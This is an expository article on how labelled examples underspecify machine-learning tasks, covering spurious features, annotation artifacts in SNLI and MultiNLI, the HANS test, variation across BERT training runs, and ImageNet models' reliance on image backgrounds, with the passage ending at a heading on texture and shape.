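# Implicit and explicit specification of task goals in learning from human data

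## What labelled examples say about a task and what they leave open

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples that people have labelled. Someone collects photographs of animals, labels each one "cow" or "camel", and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule linking the pictures to the words. Nobody writes down the rule, and for many tasks nobody could. People recognise a cow at once, for example, but would struggle to define one in pixels. The labelled examples therefore have to specify the whole task, but the same labels can fit more than one task.

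*Implicit specification* means conveying a task only through examples, labels or preference votes, so that the learner must infer what counts. *Explicit specification* means stating what counts, either by marking features in the data or by describing it in words, as in an instruction, a written list of grading criteria (a rubric) or a document describing how a model should behave (a model spec). In the late 2010s, researchers began documenting failures of implicit specification in datasets of sentence pairs and photographs. By 2026, developers of chat assistants were using rubrics and long written specs alongside human votes. How much an explicit statement can add depends on how much the examples leave open, and a simple case with some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much that is.

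### Rules, errors and the held-out test

A *classifier* is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard measure of how well a classifier h fits a training sample S, which is simply the share of examples it gets wrong:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in S : h(x) \neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

Training searches for a classifier with a low error rate on the training examples. Most algorithms minimise a smoother measure of misfit, the *loss*, but the two can be treated as interchangeable here. Developers care about how the model performs on new inputs, so they set aside a random part of the data before training and score the finished model on it. This *held-out test* can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples. It relies on the assumption that future inputs will come from the same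 source, in the same proportions, as the training data. An *out-of-distribution test* instead deliberately uses data that differ systematically from the training set.

A *feature* is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the label. *Core features* are the ones the task's designers intend to determine the label. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Researchers call spurious features *annotation artifacts* when they come from annotators' habits, as in the sentence-pair datasets.

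*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to define a task. An intensional definition describes the task, for example "the output is a transcription of the audio". An extensional definition is the set of input-output pairs. In ordinary supervised learning, people have both definitions, but the model gets only the pairs.

### Ten thousand cows and camels

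A popular example in the field comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a thought experiment where a network learns to tell cows from camels by the colour of the landscape. Later writers often credit the example to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), but that study didn't include camels. It did show that a commercial tagging service recognised cows on an Alpine pasture and missed them on a beach. In its main experiment, which used automatic wildlife cameras, a classifier's error rose from 19% at the camera sites in its training data to 41% at new sites.

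In a hypothetical set of 10,000 labelled photographs, half show cows on grass and half show camels on sand. One rule labels a picture "cow" if it contains a cow-shaped animal, and another does so if the ground is green. Both rules label all 10,000 photographs correctly, and both would score perfectly on any held-out test from the same collection. Adding 100,000 photographs of the same kind would not show which rule is intended. This is an *ambiguous training set*, meaning that two features predict the label equally well.

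Suppose 100 of the photographs, 1% of the total, are replaced with 50 of cows on beaches and 50 of camels in meadows. These are *disambiguating examples*, on which the competing rules give different answers. The shape rule still makes no errors, and the grass rule makes 100. As *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) puts it, using the background "barely hurts the loss". The grass rule would score zero on a test containing only cows on beaches, but a developer who sees it score 99% on the held-out test has little reason to look for a problem.

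Real labels also contain mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Suppose annotators mislabel 200 of the 10,000 photographs at random, a modest 2%. On average, 198 of these are ordinary photographs and 2 are exceptions. The shape rule now disagrees with the label 200 times. The grass rule disagrees with it 296 times, on the 198 mislabelled ordinary photographs and the 98 correctly labelled exceptions, and matches the wrong labels on the other two exceptions.

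| Training set | Errors of the shape rule | Errors of the grass rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and cow always coincide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of photographs break the link | 0 | 100 (1.00%) | 100 |
| 1% break the link, 2% of labels wrong | 200 (2.00%) | 296 (2.96%) | 96 |

The difference between the rules hardly moves. But the correct rule no longer has a perfect score to set it apart, and two thirds of the photographs that contradict the grass rule are plain mistakes. Judged by the ground alone, a cow on a beach and a desert camel that somebody mislabelled "cow" are the same event. (Northcutt and his co-authors found that real label errors are mostly systematic, tiger for cheetah and the like, so random flips are a simplification.)

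In general the difference is n(1−γ)(1−2η), where n is the number of photographs, γ the share in which the ground matches the animal and η the share of wrong labels. The same expression appears in a theorem in Qiao and Low's *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), which concerns a linear classifier with far more adjustable weights than training examples. It can reach zero training error whichever feature it relies on, because it can memorise the examples that feature gets wrong. Which feature it ends up relying on then depends on the total size of the weights, which gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, tends to keep small. Relying on the spurious feature means memorising more examples, but relying on the core feature may need larger weights to begin with. If that extra size, measured in squared weights, is at least n(1−γ)(1−2η)C, where C is the average increase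 in squared weights from memorising one example, then with high probability the classifier built on the spurious feature has total weights no larger than the one built on the core feature, and training tends to favour it.

With the cow numbers, the threshold is 96C. Ten times as many photographs, with the same proportion of exceptions, would raise it to 960C, so more data helps as long as some of it breaks the link. In Qiao and Low's simulation, which used 1,000 examples and a 99% correlation, the classifier handled the exceptions almost perfectly when the labels were clean and did worse on them as the noise rose. On real photographs, the training methods that resisted noise in the simulations did not clearly beat ordinary training. Qiao and Low conjecture that the failure is milder in practice, partly because a spurious feature is not always the easier one to learn.

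*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that even a few exceptions should be enough to rule out a feature. If grass accompanies cows in only 80% of pictures, then grass cannot be what "cow" means, and a learner could discard it on that evidence alone. The paper also concedes that this standard is strict. When some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, as with 2% label noise, the shape rule has exceptions too, and a learner that tolerates none starts to discard the features of cows as well.

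### The set of rules that fit

Fitting the data therefore narrows the candidates down to a set, which may contain rules with very little in common:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

Here F is the collection of all rules the model can express, L(f) is the loss of rule f on the data, and ε is the largest loss that still counts as a good fit. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* and prove the point in the first row of the table. When colour and shape coincide in the training data, the set contains every rule that sorts correctly by colour and every rule that sorts correctly by shape, and no rule does both.

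A fixed loss threshold is awkward when labels are noisy, because even the right rule has a loss of 2%. Statisticians instead compare each model's error with that of a good reference model. The models close enough to the reference form a *Rashomon set*, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as every model whose error is within ε of the reference model's. If the shape rule is the reference and ε is one percentage point, the set includes the grass rule, whose error differs by 0.96 points. A reasonable value of ε depends on the application.

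D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave the condition its current name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a pipeline (the whole procedure from data to trained model) *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data, as they did in the paper's experiments on image, text and medical models. If held-out performance is the only basis for selection, which of them the pipeline returns is arbitrary.

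They distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which using the spurious feature improves the score. If many of the animals are too far away to make out, for example, the ground is the best available clue, and the classifier with the lowest error has to use it. The wrong rule then scores best on a held-out test, whereas under underspecification the competing rules score equally well. The remedies differ because an underspecified pipeline can in principle produce a better rule without losing accuracy.

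### What chooses within the set

When several rules fit the labelled examples, which one a learner adopts depends by default on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some of those rules over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) illustrates this with a puzzle. Told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one learner might propose "3,4 -> 5", assuming that the numbers count upwards, and another might propose "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Both rules are consistent with the single example given.

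Some of this bias comes from limits on the rules a model can express. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and did no better than chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have learned that rule, because its design treats all parts of an image alike.

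More often, the bias is a preference among rules that the model could express equally well. Scimeca and colleagues measured this preference by training networks on images in which several features, including colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly, then testing them on images where the features disagreed. The networks strongly preferred colour. Two of the three network designs relied on it almost exclusively and scored no better than chance when judged by any other feature. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age, though less strongly. The rankings held across ten random starting points. Scimeca and colleagues attribute them to simplicity, arguing that networks are more likely to learn features with short descriptions because far more settings of their weights correspond to those features.

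Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the theory does not support the idea that simple rules are the right ones. Theorems connect the simplicity of a whole *class* of models, but not of an individual model, with reliable performance on new data. Even these theorems guarantee only that error on new data from the same source will resemble error on the training data, which is also true of the grass rule.

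People who want a particular rule have other ways to get it. They can add an example on which the two rules disagree, such as a cow on a beach. Adding more cows in meadows would not separate the rules. Query-by-committee, an established technique that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) places in the same family of ideas, selects for labelling exactly those inputs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. People can also annotate the examples, for instance by recording the background of every photograph so that the training procedure can discount it. If the model can use verbal instructions, they can tell it to classify by the animal and ignore the ground.

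### Spurious relative to a purpose

All of these remedies require someone to know which rule is the right one, and the data do not contain that information. Suppose a land surveyor wants to sort pictures into pasture and desert. The surveyor could use the original 10,000 photographs, in the same two piles, as the training set. The ground would then be the core feature and the animal the spurious one, even though no correlation in the dataset had changed.

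Statistics textbooks define a correlation as spurious when neither variable causes the other, a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Machine-learning researchers rarely use it. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) read 287 papers and coded why each one called a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful (80) and that a human would not use it (53), and some papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causation. The coding involved a good deal of judgement, so the exact shares deserve less weight than the finding that very few papers used the textbook definition. That definition is also not always useful. Bell and Wang point out that the tides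 and the brightness of the night both follow the moon. A model could therefore predict tides from brightness fairly well, even though neither causes the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues offer the best candidate for a purely statistical test for spurious correlations. They call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past, and they propose to detect this by comparing environments. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is unstable and the learner should drop it. This comparison provides evidence, but somebody has to choose the environments. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation survives every conceivable change of data, so whoever chooses the environments also decides which correlations count as sound.

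Such decisions are often written down in the guidelines that annotators follow. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) note in *Let Guidelines Guide You* that standard practice discards them, because annotators record only the label and the model trains on labels alone. They instead had annotators record which guideline applied to each example. In a small trial, two annotators did this for 200 news sentences, using a list of 12 guidelines to decide whether each sentence was subjective or objective, while another pair recorded only labels. Recording the guideline took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for labels alone. The two annotators who recorded guidelines agreed much less often on the guideline than on the label. In most cases where they picked different guidelines, they still gave the sentence the same label, so the labels alone would have hidden most of these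 disagreements.

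## Sentence-pair labels: SNLI, MultiNLI and the HANS test

Models rarely receive the guidelines annotators follow, but those guidelines can still leave traces in the data. A well-documented case is *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and chooses one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely false, and *neutral* if it might be true. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise doesn't specify the dogs' ages or why they are running.

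Early datasets for this task held between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of pairs. In 2015 Samuel Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000. They showed captions of Flickr photographs to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. For each caption, the workers wrote three sentences, one for each label. MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs, used the same method but took its premises from more varied sources, including fiction, letters, telephone conversations and a report on the 9/11 attacks.

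This method produces equal numbers of the three labels, and most of the labels are correct. But it leaves workers to decide how to make a sentence neutral or contradictory, and those who write thousands of such sentences develop habits.

### Classifiers that never see the premise

The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a program that sees only one of them should do little better than guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres that also appear in the training data and 52.3% on new genres, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for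 always choosing the most common label.

To find out what gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their *pointwise mutual information* with each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is zero when word w and label c occur together no more often than by chance, and it rises as the word becomes a better sign of the label. Negations such as "nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Workers writing neutral sentences added details that the premise doesn't settle, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" or a clause with "because".

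The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Every word came from the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others. No single habit explains much of the 67%, since even the words that best indicated a label were fairly rare.

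Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated the task with the two dogs in the field. The entailed sentence in that example drops the number of dogs and contains "animals" and "outdoors". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly linked to entailment. The example's neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", as many workers' neutral sentences did. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the example primed the workers. This inference rests on the resemblance, because no comparison group worked without the example, but it is fairly convincing.

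To test whether models that see both sentences use clues in the data, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and a hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. They ran three strong inference models on both parts. The best model, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On the MultiNLI genres seen in training, it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. The other two models showed similar gaps.

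Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts, but the split supports a somewhat weaker claim. The hard part contains only pairs that fastText got wrong, so a model that gets 72.7% there must often be using the premise. Pairs without a tell-tale word may also be harder for other reasons. Still, two thirds of the test set can be answered without doing the task, which an overall score of 86.5% doesn't show.

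Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural classifier. On six of them, the classifier did better than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Accuracy without the premise | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
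| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from linguistic annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation, then human judgement | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic paraphrases, then human judgement | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed, then human judgement | 85.3% | 85.3% |
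| SICK | Rule-based edits, then human judgement | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced by one of two nouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photograph captions, then human judgement | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The largest gains over the score for the most common label are on the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote for the purpose. But datasets made without such writers sometimes contained clues too. In FN+, non-entailed hypotheses were made by replacing one word with a poor substitute, which often produced broken English such as "That is the way the system creations". The classifier apparently used grammaticality as a clue. Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses. Of 50 that the classifier had correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it had correctly labelled as entailed.

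In SPR, by contrast, a reader can tell without a premise that the hypothesis "Experts were sentient" is true and that "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge is not strictly wrong, although it isn't inference from a premise. A feature that predicts the label from one sentence alone is therefore not always an artifact of annotation.

### Three shortcuts and the HANS test

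A model can also compare the two sentences and still follow the wrong rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI merely checked whether the premise contained the words of the hypothesis. They described three versions of this shortcut and counted the training pairs that fit or contradicted each one.

| Shortcut | A pair it gets wrong | Training pairs that fit it | Training pairs that break it |
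|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

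Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so their counts overlap. The broadest gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs it applies to. Its 261 exceptions are less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs, so mislabeling all of them lowers a model's training accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. (In the cow example, the disambiguating photographs were 1% of the total.) In 133 of the exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negative, and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

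HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is an out-of-distribution test on which the shortcuts visibly fail. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong one for the rest. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment" because the two were often hard to tell apart, so random guessing scores 50%.

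McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The strongest was BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. McCoy and colleagues *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they trained it further, on the smaller MultiNLI dataset. All four models labelled almost every pair correctly where the shortcut works, but most scores were below 10% where it fails. BERT scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models were following a wrong rule.

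People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so the overlap rule probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues think BERT probably had the syntactic information it needed for HANS, despite its poor score, but that MultiNLI "did not make it clear how that information applies to inference". Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT handles subject-verb agreement, which requires some way of telling a subject from an object. They think it unlikely that fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset erased this ability.

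To test this explanation, they added the missing evidence to the training set in the form of 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the models. Most then did very well on HANS, except for a model that does not use word order and so cannot represent some of the distinctions. BERT learned the better rule without losing accuracy on MultiNLI, where it went from 84.1% to 84.4%, but two of the other models lost several points there.

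The models might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the added data. BERT did well on some kinds of sentence it had not seen, including those that open with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0% on entailed passives. The added pairs still included many passive premises labelled "non-entailment", and BERT had apparently learned that passives never entail anything. The added pairs also improved results on a separate dataset of comparisons between animals and people, which uses neither the templates nor the vocabulary of HANS. The improvement was large for short sentences and modest for long ones. Disambiguating examples therefore help, but they can replace one shortcut with another if their coverage is uneven.

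### One hundred copies of BERT

Each of those results came from a particular training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and tested every copy on HANS. All the runs used the same pretrained weights and the same labelled pairs. They differed only in the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

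| Test pairs | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped: "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase: "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive: "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 4% | 1% |

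On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, any two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong, though some of those 526 arguably have the wrong label in the dataset. On the swapped sentences, however, one copy got every pair wrong and another got two thirds right.

That difference must come from the shuffling of the examples and a few random numbers, neither of which has anything to do with English grammar. Every copy trained on the same labels, and their MultiNLI scores lie within 1.2 percentage points of each other, so neither the labels nor the fit to the data can explain it. This is underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it, in a dataset that nobody designed to be ambiguous. McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that many different settings of the weights reach a similarly low loss, and small chance differences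 determine which of them a training run ends up with.

The spread was not purely random, however, because nearly all the copies leaned towards word overlap, to varying degrees. Even the best copy scored only 66% on the swaps, where guessing gives 50%, and all 100 failed on the passives. If the choice of rule had been entirely random, some copies should have followed the grammar reliably. The labels were consistent with several rules, and BERT's inductive bias favoured the wrong ones. A developer who looked only at MultiNLI scores would not have seen this.

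McCoy and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to use a model with stronger built-in preferences among rules that fit the training data equally well. Pretraining can supply some of these preferences. The second is to train on more of the constructions where the rules differ.

### Filtering and balancing the data

Dataset builders could also try to remove the clues, most simply by deleting every pair that a classifier can label without the premise and training on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues considered this and gave two reasons for caution.

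Deleting pairs that contain artifacts can create new ones. "No" is a strong sign of contradiction in SNLI, but if the builders delete every contradiction that contains it, the word becomes a clue to neutral or entailment instead. Deletion also removes things that a model ought to learn. "Animal" signals entailment partly because a dog is an animal, and a model trained without such pairs may not learn this. Each of these pairs is correct on its own, and the problem is their proportions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore thought it might be better to balance the artifacts, so that each clue appears equally often with every label.

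Builders of other datasets had already tried this. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, a talk by Schwartz (2022), gives an example from VQA, a collection of questions about pictures. "Tennis" was the answer to 40% of its questions beginning "What sport is this", and "yes" was the answer to 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". For the second version, VQA's builders paired each question with another picture that called for a different answer. Other teams used *adversarial filtering*, in which a model attempts the examples and the builders discard the ones it solves easily.

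Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in the paper *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this leads to an arms race. On HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, the first models scored 47%, and within a year or two larger ones reached 93%. Builders respond with stricter filters, and larger models find subtler correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any amount of balancing can settle the matter, and they start from a standard that Matt Gardner and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It requires that no single word carry any information about the label:

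$$p(y \mid w) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \quad \text{for every word } w \text{ and label } y$$

Here |Y| is the number of labels. Four film reviews meet this standard. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so each of the four words appears once with each label. A model can fit this training set perfectly by learning how "not" works or by memorising the four phrases. A model that memorised "very good" as positive will mislabel "not very good", and it can only guess the label of "good" alone.

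The builders could also balance pairs of words to remove more shortcuts. But the reviews are only two words long, so each review would have to appear equally often as positive and negative, leaving nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would have the same effect on any dataset.

This argument concerns extremes, and nobody balances whole documents against each other. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the signal. They also acknowledge that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data, as the extra pairs did for HANS. Their argument does show that balancing is not guaranteed to work, and someone still has to decide which correlations to remove.

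Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. For example, they assume that a person who receives a gift is probably pleased, and that a question about "the president" probably concerns the current one. These assumptions sometimes fail, so they are spurious by the strictest definition, but a reader without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they see good reason to keep models from learning.

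In place of balancing they suggest three changes of practice:

- **Richer contexts.** Builders can add negation, sarcasm and metaphor to the training data, so that a model learns when "amazing" stops being praise, rather than unlearning that it usually is.
- **Permission to abstain or ask.** Most tasks force a choice from a fixed list of labels, which rewards a guess from weak clues. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier a review whose writer was greatly surprised that a film "turned out different" from what they had expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence.
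- **Fewer training examples.** A large pretrained model that needs only a few dozen examples, or none, has less opportunity to pick up annotators' habits. It may still bring correlations from its pretraining.

### When language models write the hypotheses

Dataset builders now often ask language models for text that crowd workers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. Then they fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone.

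| Writer of the hypotheses | BERT's accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The clues were also cruder. A simple classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each of the machine-written sets, while on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all it wrote. Swimming, like sleeping, rules out most other activities, and GPT-4 used it far more often than people used sleeping.

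Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI, so these sentences were not careless mistakes. The dataset with the most accurate labels was also the easiest to solve without the premise, a flaw that checking pairs one at a time would have missed.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, traces many of the give-away words to the example in the prompt. "There" indicated entailment in GPT-4's sentences, "someone" indicated neutral in Llama's, and "couch" indicated contradiction in Mistral's. The example with the two dogs seems to have influenced the models as it had influenced the workers, though the evidence is again only that their sentences resemble the example. The study looked at raw output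 from 2023 models, and many dataset builders filter such text before using it.

Training a classifier without the premise remains a routine check. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Hebrew inference dataset converted from existing question-answering, summarisation and paraphrase datasets. The paper applies the check to a sample of 708 pairs, balanced across the three labels.

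### Later models on HANS and similar tests

Older models fine-tuned on MultiNLI still show the older shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for them. A language model reads training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns as small programs, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains a given word. The procedure keeps the patterns that predict a label, rewrites sentences to remove each pattern while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis, and records whether the classifier's prediction changes.

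The last step matters because a model may not use every clue in the data. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine, including word overlap and negation. RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, relied on six and was not affected by the signs of contradiction that influenced BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to form balanced groups of training examples, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points, a partial improvement.

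Current chat models usually learn the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MultiNLI, and developers seldom publish their scores on it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported results on an inference benchmark. They ran six Llama and Mistral models on five such benchmarks, including HANS. With no examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on all but one. A single example improved the scores considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Larger models did better, and the best reached 80 to 90% on some of the benchmarks. This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's suggestion that a capable pretrained model needs few examples, though the study did not isolate the effect of avoiding MultiNLI's artifacts.

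Small models still struggle with HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with worked examples in the prompt. In the same paper, an attempt to strengthen the parts of the network that track grammatical links between distant words raised the score to 54.9%.

Related tests set grammar or logic against plausibility. A syllogism's conclusion can follow from its premises but be unbelievable, or be believable but not follow. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on such cases. Six judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. The answers of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, matched believability 14.5 percentage points more often than they matched validity.

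Time to reason before answering can also help. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested whether models could tell who did what to whom in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about the most deeply nested sentences in its reported comparison, Claude scored 18.0% when the events were plausible and 15.6% when they were not. With reasoning mode on, its scores rose to 58.8% and 60.8%. Reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more with plausible sentences than with implausible ones, so it did not reduce their dependence on plausibility in the same way. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models.

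Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Madaan and colleagues tested, still made errors on MultiNLI, but of a different kind. They read 40 of its supposed mistakes and found some ambiguity in every one. A separate project had collected 100 human labels for each of these sentence pairs. On one pair, whose label depended on an unstated attitude towards Cuba, 31 of the 100 annotators had chosen the same answer as the model, which MultiNLI counted as wrong. On another, the model agreed with the majority of the 100 but was marked wrong because MultiNLI's label differed.

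## Image labels: ImageNet and chest X-rays

An image label usually specifies even less than a sentence-pair label. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, with about 1,300 training photographs for each, and every photograph is labeled with one category. The label "otter" means that the picture contains an otter. It does not specify where the otter is, how much of the picture it fills, what else is there, or whether a classifier should go by the animal's outline, its fur or the water around it.

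An ImageNet photograph may also show objects that its single label doesn't name. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) cites a relabelling project that found several objects in 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs. A picture labelled "car wheel" often shows a whole car, for which ImageNet has other labels.

Photographers also add regularities, because they tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured this using annotators' boxes around ImageNet's objects, and found that the typical object is near the centre and takes up about half the picture. They then cut objects out, used an image-editing program to fill the holes, and pasted the objects at smaller sizes onto either their own background or one from another category. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, scored 76% on the original photographs.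 When the object took up a quarter of the picture, it scored 66% with the object's own background and 47% with the other. At a sixteenth of the picture, the scores were 39% and 9%. Pasted rectangles look odd, and they blend in better with their own background, which may exaggerate the gap between the two scores. Even so, the network was clearly using the background, and depended on it most when the object was small.

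### Texture against shape

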